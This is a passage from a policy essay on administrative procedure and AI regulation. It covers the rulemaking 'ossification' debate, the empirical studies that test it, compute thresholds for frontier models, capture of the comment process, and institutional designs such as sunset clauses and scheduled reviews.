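The law professor Thomas McGarity made "ossification" a standard term, though he credits the word to Donald Elliott, a former lawyer for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that notice-and-comment rulemaking carried so many extra procedures, analyses and outside reviews that it had lost much of its advantage over deciding matters case by case. He expected agencies to leave needed rules unwritten, take too long over others, abandon proposals halfway, and turn to guidance and other informal tools that give the public less say.

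McGarity considered courts the main cause. An agency that expects a lawsuit has to assemble a record that answers every serious objection, and he thought writing this justification might take longer than any other part of rulemaking. Richard Pierce, another law professor, added that courts struck down about half of the rules they reviewed. An agency that expects to spend five or ten years on a rule and then face even odds in court will write few rules.

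Bagley adds political bias to the complaint about slowness. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), he argues that no procedure is neutral, because making government action harder helps whoever benefits from the status quo. His example is the Regulatory Accountability Act, a Republican bill that would have required hearings with cross-examination before agencies could issue the most important rules. Its opponents understood that the extra steps would block regulation, and Bagley asks why they did not also try to remove some existing steps.

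Bagley blames the beliefs that procedure makes agencies legitimate and that it keeps special interests from capturing them. He considers both exaggerated. The second took hold in the 1960s and 1970s, when liberal lawyers came to think that only intensive review by judges could stop powerful groups from getting special favors, according to an essay from the Niskanen Center. Bagley also warns against designing the law "around fears of a pathological presidency," since the resulting procedures would outlast the president.

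That warning applies to any attempt to protect AI policy from calls like the one Sacks made. But most of the burdens Bagley describes fall on agencies, not presidents. *The Hostile Turn in Administrative Procedure, and the Ad Hoc Exceptions* traces how Congress kept adding requirements for agencies from the 1960s on, while the courts kept the president's own actions outside the APA. Trump could therefore exempt favored companies from tariffs, but not their competitors, with almost no risk from the courts. Someone could consistently want less procedure for an agency writing an AI testing rule, as Bagley does, and more for a president, who faces none when canceling such a rule by telephone.

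### Tests of the ossification thesis

In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) collected every rule that the Interior Department proposed for public comment between 1950 and 1990. They chose Interior because its main agencies existed throughout the period and dealt with many subjects, from endangered species to free speech in national parks. They compared the years before 1976, when the supposed causes of ossification were still developing, with the years after.

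| Measure | Through 1975 | From 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules proposed and finished per year | Baseline | More than 50% higher |
| Proposals that became final rules | Nearly 89% | Nearly 88% |
| Final rules finished within 200 days of the proposal | About 80% | About 40% |
| Final rules finished within a year | About 90% | About 65% |
| Average length of a final National Park Service rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

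The department wrote more rules than before and abandoned hardly any more of its proposals, which contradicts two of McGarity's predictions. Rules did take longer, but only 17 of about 2,700 took five years or more. Some of the extra time went into explaining decisions. In 1959 the Park Service could deal with public comments on a rule in one sentence, without saying whether it had received any. In 1986 it spent nearly 6,000 words summarizing and answering comments on a rule about signs and structures in Lafayette Park, across from the White House.

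Other studies have similar findings. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, Yackee and Yackee (2010) studied all federal agencies writing rules from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements did not generally slow them down. William Jordan examined 61 rules that the D.C. Circuit had sent back to agencies and found only five cases where the agency could not recover its policy. According to Jotwell, a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

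The evidence is mixed on whether agencies use informal tools, such as guidance documents, to avoid burdensome rulemaking. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *The human cost of regulatory ossification*, McGarity previewed Senate testimony about agencies that did. But Connor Raso counted the important guidance documents of five agencies from 1996 to 2006 and found, on average, only about eight for every hundred rules.

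Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Interior study began timing rules too late. Agencies do much of their work before they publish a proposal, because a court may reject a final rule that the proposal did not foreshadow. In 90 EPA rulemakings on toxic air pollution, the agency spent an average of four years preparing the proposal and a year and a half finishing the rule. At that ratio, a rule finished two years after its proposal would have taken more than seven years in all.

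Pierce also conceded that most rules are routine and that agencies can finish those quickly. He would apply the thesis only to rules with high stakes and organized opponents, about a hundred a year, which the White House classes as economically significant. Averages over thousands of minor rules are little evidence about them. The Interior study could not count rules that officials never proposed because they dreaded the process. But Pierce admitted that nobody had systematically measured how long the high-stakes rules take, so his evidence is a collection of examples.

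The ossification thesis has held up poorly as a general description of American rulemaking. It is more plausible for expensive, technical rules that rich companies oppose, which would include a compulsory testing rule for frontier models. Seven years is a long time in AI. In November 2026, ChatGPT had been available for only four years. A paper from the Mercatus Center argues that for the biggest rules, getting the decision right can be worth the delay. That argument is more convincing for power plants, which last for decades, than for AI models, which developers replace within months.

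### Rules that change out of sight

A delay in issuing a rule would matter less if the agency could easily fix the rule afterward. In *Dynamic Rulemaking* (2017), Wagner, West and colleagues followed 183 rules at the EPA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The agencies had revised 73% of them at least once, for a total of 462 revisions. OSHA made 189 changes to a single rule. So publication does not prevent later changes to a rule, at least at these three agencies.

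But only a third of the revisions went through formal notice and comment. For another quarter, outsiders had some other chance to respond, often after the fact. Many of the revisions, such as replacing an "of" with an "or" in a table, were trivial enough to qualify for the good-cause exception. Others mattered more. OSHA changed "should" to "shall" in a safety standard for concrete construction, which turned advice into a duty, and described the change as a correction. The EPA exempted a group of businesses that used cleaning solvents from a permit program without first asking for comments.

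Wagner and colleagues found that regulated companies prompted many of the revisions. This weakens the claim that procedure keeps agencies from correcting their mistakes, but it also shows a risk for AI safety rules. A developer that could not get a testing rule repealed might still persuade an agency to make a series of technical amendments, each too small to require public comment. In one case, the EPA revised a chemical testing rule five times in six years without notice and comment, and the combined effect was probably significant.

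### Counting computing power

Even a quickly written rule can go out of date if it defines danger by a measure that new technology soon makes obsolete. Blais and Wagner (2008), in *Emerging Science, Adaptive Regulation, and the Problem of Rulemaking Ruts*, observed that three decades of new environmental information had only a limited effect on environmental policy. AI policy has a similar problem when it defines danger by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

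Officials in Washington and Brussels had good reasons to choose training compute as their measure. Developers can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can check it against the hardware used, and models trained with more compute had generally been more capable. Biden's 2023 order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, above any model known at the time, so that it would apply only to the next generation. The EU set its threshold at 10^25, around the estimated scale of OpenAI's GPT-4. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses "systemic risk," and its developer must test it for dangers, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

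The link between compute and capability has since loosened. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. If that rate holds, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take

10^26 × 2^(−t/8)

operations after t months. It will take only 10^25 after about 27 months, so a model as capable as those the American line was meant to catch could then come in at a tenth of it.

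The Chinese company DeepSeek provided an early example. Its V3 model used about 37 billion parameters for each token, or fragment of text, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of training compute is six times the product of those two numbers, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. By most estimates, the extra training did not take R1 above the threshold.

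Two other methods weaken the measure further. Developers now let models do much more computing when answering a question, which training compute does not include. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one and gains some of its abilities at a fraction of the cost. The threshold can also cover too many models. As companies spend more on hardware, ordinary models cross it, and Epoch had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by the middle of 2025. In the break-even model, each of these changes lowers p, the chance that the policy is still right.

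| | Threshold | Who can change it | Another way to cover a smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order of 2023, since revoked | 10^26 | The Commerce Secretary or the president | The secretary could redefine the covered models |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months | The Commission can designate a model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users |
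| California's SB 53 | 10^26, counting later fine-tuning | The legislature, with the governor's signature | None, but from 2027 a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year |

An outdated number is therefore a bigger danger in California than in Brussels, even though critics more often call the EU rigid. Moving the start dates in the AI Act took a full legislative process, but legislators expected the compute threshold to become outdated and gave the Commission a shorter way to change it. In Washington, Trump revoked the order before its threshold became obsolete, so lock-in was never the problem.

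Anyone with the power to update a threshold can also weaken it. A developer that wanted the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 would have to convince the Commission, and the Parliament or the Council could still object. Under Biden's order, it would have had to convince only one cabinet secretary. The classified test in the June 2026 order has no number to go out of date, but outsiders cannot tell when officials change it.

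Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the threshold was meant only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. That is reasonable as long as someone can examine a dangerous model that falls below it. The EU's designation power meets this condition on paper, but SB 53 does not.

### Who fills the comment file

Procedures that are open to everyone can still favor those who can afford to use them. In a 2006 study of more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments, Jason and Susan Yackee found that agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but found no such effect for other groups. Businesses also sent more than half of the comments. Part of their influence may have come from better information about costs, which agencies are supposed to consider. The study deliberately looked at rules that attracted little public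 attention.

The imbalance can begin before an agency publishes a proposal. While preparing its proposals on toxic air pollution, the EPA recorded an average of more than a hundred communications with regulated companies for each rule. The imbalance varies by agency, however. Well-organized groups often oppose each other over OSHA's rules. At the FCC, about 63% of the revisions that Wagner and colleagues studied drew diverse views on the record, many through competing petitions. Wagner, West and colleagues (2021) later concluded that parts of the FCC's approach might, with adjustments, promote better deliberation elsewhere.

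The best-known example of abuse also comes from the FCC, which received about 22 million comments on its 2017 proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, and a college student who opposed the repeal had submitted another 7.7 million. Agencies do not count comments as votes, so the fake comments probably changed little. But AI systems can now write millions of comments that do not look alike.

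These findings undercut the idea that a comment period gives everyone an equal hearing, but they do not show that a private phone call is fairer. A comment from Meta on a testing rule would be public, so a safety group with two employees could answer it. A company with a hundred lawyers would still have a large advantage.

### The same tools in other hands

Procedure protects whatever policy is already in force, including deregulation. A Cato Institute article on Trump's first term describes how both sides changed their minds about procedure when the government began repealing rules. Groups that had long complained about cost-benefit analysis demanded to see one that the Labor Department had reportedly left out of a proposal on pooling restaurant tips, while the usual supporters of such analysis kept quiet. A federal court blocked an attempt to loosen limits on methane leaks partly because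 the Interior Department had not analyzed the effects on small businesses, a requirement that supporters of regulation had often criticized.

An administration that repealed an AI testing rule could also protect the repeal with detailed findings, for example that testing had delayed useful products and found no problems. If supporters of safety rules lobby for more procedure now, that procedure may later make it harder for them to reverse such a repeal.

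An administration can also entrench its policies by ignoring procedure. In a Notice & Comment essay on Trump's second term, Price describes a technique he calls "shock-and-awe deterrence." The administration suspended all federal funding to several major research universities without following the steps the law requires, then negotiated settlements. Columbia agreed to pay $221 million. Price expects the effect to outlast the administration, because a university that wants to resume its diversity programs under a friendlier president must consider what the next unfriendly one might do.

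The administration has also begun to use the False Claims Act to police federal contractors' compliance with discrimination and immigration law. The Act lets individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, so private lawsuits could add to the pressure if courts accept this use of it. Price doesn't claim to know whether officials intended any of this as entrenchment. He predicts that the next Democratic president will copy the methods, perhaps by stripping staff and money from immigration enforcement.

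The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic could similarly make other AI developers hesitate to refuse a contract term, even if the courts eventually throw out what remains of the designation. This is speculation, but it fits Price's argument that fear of punishment can preserve a policy that isn't written in any rule.

Weakening formal procedure would not necessarily leave policy free to change. In *The 100 Days That Put the Nail in the Coffin*, their paper on the demise of administrative law, Frotman and Lipton accuse the second Trump administration of misusing interim rules and emergency exceptions, and of changing compliance dates without any rulemaking. Critics like Bagley compare today's procedures with a nimble government that pursues the public good, but weaker procedures could also produce a government that acts quickly and makes its actions hard to undo.

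### The right of an elected president to overrule officials

The strongest objection to procedural entrenchment applies whether the protected policy is good or bad. Voters elect a president to change things, and their choice matters less if officials can surround their preferred policies with enough procedural steps.

This problem is clearest when outgoing administrations rush to finish rules and move political appointees into permanent jobs before a new president arrives, a practice Mendelson (2003) examined in *Agency Burrowing*. By one count, Jimmy Carter's administration issued 172 of these "midnight" regulations, and George H. W. Bush's took about a hundred last-minute actions. The Federal Register's page count, a rough measure of regulatory activity, rises by an average of 29% after an election that replaces the administration.

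Critics of burrowing argue that it lets an outgoing administration use authority the voters have just withdrawn. The new president must spend time and staff on undoing rules instead of carrying out the program that won the election, and may have to rely on officials who oppose that program. Biden's diffusion rule on chip exports is a recent example of such a rule.

Mendelson nevertheless thinks burrowing can sometimes make government more accountable. A finished rule gives the public something specific to discuss and a benchmark for judging the new administration. It also forces that administration to act openly if it wants a different policy. An agency that writes down limits on its own discretion makes its conduct easier to monitor.

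Three rules from the end of Bill Clinton's presidency had different fates. In January 2001 the EPA cut the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. George W. Bush's administration delayed the change, drew heavy criticism, ordered new scientific reviews, and then kept the limit of 10. Congress struck down a rule on workplace injuries within four months, and Bush signed the repeal. A third rule, which barred most road building on nearly 60 million acres of national forest, went through years of litigation. Bush's officials replaced it in 2005, and a court reinstated it the next year. Issuing the rules just before Clinton left office gave the public an arsenic limit to defend, but it did not save the workplace rule from a determined majority in Congress. Of the three, the forest rule best supports the complaint that procedure frustrates elections.

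Some conservatives draw a much broader conclusion from the democratic objection. Pestritto (2025) describes Trump's second term as the most extensive effort since the New Deal to recover power that the elected branches gave away to a "permanent bureaucratic class." Senator Eric Schmitt, in Notice & Comment, calls deregulation "constitutional repair" and presents presidential control of agencies as a form of accountability. On this view, a National Security Agency official who decides which AI models need review has no mandate, and a president who overrules that official is doing what voters elected him to do.

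This argument is good against letting officials block a president indefinitely, but much weaker against making him wait a few days or explain himself. Trump's election gave him the authority to cancel the AI order, but nobody had elected Sacks. Voters can also hold a president responsible for a decision only if they know about it and have some idea why he made it. Mendelson makes a related point when she doubts that maximum presidential control is enough to keep agencies accountable.

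Presidents have always taken advice from friends, and many of Trump's supporters may have voted for him partly because he listens to business leaders more than to officials. A rule that treated every such conversation as suspect would replace those voters' judgment with that of the people who wrote the rule.

### Designs that invite revision

A better design would make it easy to correct an outdated policy publicly and hard to drop a sound one just because a friend advised it. American law has three long-established models for this.

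A sunset clause ends a law or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and some three dozen states soon had similar laws. Legislators found the reviews time-consuming and closed few important agencies, and about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws by the early 1990s. Sunsets have worked better for single controversial powers. Parts of the Patriot Act were due to expire in June 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The deadline forced Congress to act, and Congress ended the bulk collection but renewed most of the other powers.

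A sunset clause can also end a policy that hardly anyone has argued against. A 2015 law protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyber threats with the government and each other. It expired at the end of September 2025 because Congress was deadlocked over the budget and Senator Rand Paul had blocked a quick renewal. Congress restored it six weeks later, but only for a few months. An AI safety policy with a sunset clause could lapse in the same way.

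Since 1977, the Clean Air Act has instead required the EPA to review its national air quality standards every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee, and to revise them if the evidence justifies it. The old standard stays in force in the meantime, so delay does not end the policy but can preserve an outdated one. The EPA has often missed its deadlines. It set a limit for lead in 1978 and left it unchanged until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90% after a court had ordered a review.

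The ozone standard is a rare test of this design under political pressure. In the summer of 2011 the EPA was ready to tighten the standard from 75 parts per billion to 70. Business groups took their objections to the White House chief of staff, William Daley, who also met with health groups. On September 2 President Barack Obama asked the agency to withdraw the rule, publicly citing, among other reasons, that the standard was due for review in 2013 anyway. The EPA missed that date too, but a statute required the review and outsiders could enforce it. They sued, a judge set a deadline, and in October 2015 the agency adopted a standard of 70.

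The president had won a four-year delay, and the scheduled review reopened the question. Four years would be far too long for a frontier model, so an AI version of the review schedule would need reviews every year or even every six months. It would also need someone with standing to sue when officials missed a deadline. Reviews take a lot of expert time, which would be hard to find at the government's small AI testing center.

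By the 1980s nearly everyone agreed that the United States had too many military bases, but members of Congress defended the ones in their own districts, and the Pentagon had not closed a major base since 1977. Under a process Congress settled on in 1990, the Pentagon proposed a list of closures to an independent commission, which held public hearings and could change the list. The president had to accept or reject the whole list. If he rejected it, he had to give the commission his reasons, and it could send him a revised version. An approved list took effect unless Congress voted down all of it within 45 days.

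This process and an earlier version in 1988 produced five rounds of closures by 2005, and Congress never rejected a list. The first four rounds closed 97 major bases. The last went less well, as its costs rose from an expected $21 billion to about $35 billion. Personal politics also affected the process. In 1995 President Clinton accepted a list that included two large Air Force repair depots, in California and Texas, but promised to keep many of the jobs there by giving the work to private contractors. Members of Congress from rival states thought he had cheated to win votes, and Congress did not authorize another round until 2001.

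In 2015 senators proposed a similar commission to pick old regulations for Congress to repeal in a single vote. For AI, a commission could publish a package every year with new thresholds, review periods and exemptions. A caller who disliked the 90-day window would then have to persuade the president to reject the whole package and say why, rather than change one number. The comparison is imperfect, because base closures hurt a few districts and helped taxpayers everywhere, while a safety package would impose its costs on a few rich companies, which could lobby the commission itself.

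A simpler design, which exists only as a proposal, would add a public explanation to the private notice that White House staff could give agencies. Before a president or agency head withdrew or weakened an AI safety policy that agencies had already cleared, those agencies would have a week to object in writing. The official could then proceed, but would have to publish the reasons for the change and an answer to the main objections. In an emergency, the change could take effect at once and the reasons could follow. Nobody would gain a veto, and an obsolete rule would last only a week longer.

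The closest precedent, the federal law on removing inspectors general, is discouraging. It requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing one of these officials, who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies. Since 2022 the notice has had to include detailed, case-specific reasons. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in one night without notice. In September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them, partly because he could give notice and fire them again 30 days later.

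A one-week waiting period for AI policy would have the same weakness if nobody could keep the old policy in force until the week ended. Congress could address this for agency rules by making a withdrawal legally ineffective until the reasons are public, which would at least give courts a definite requirement to enforce. This would not help with an unsigned draft order, which already has no legal effect.
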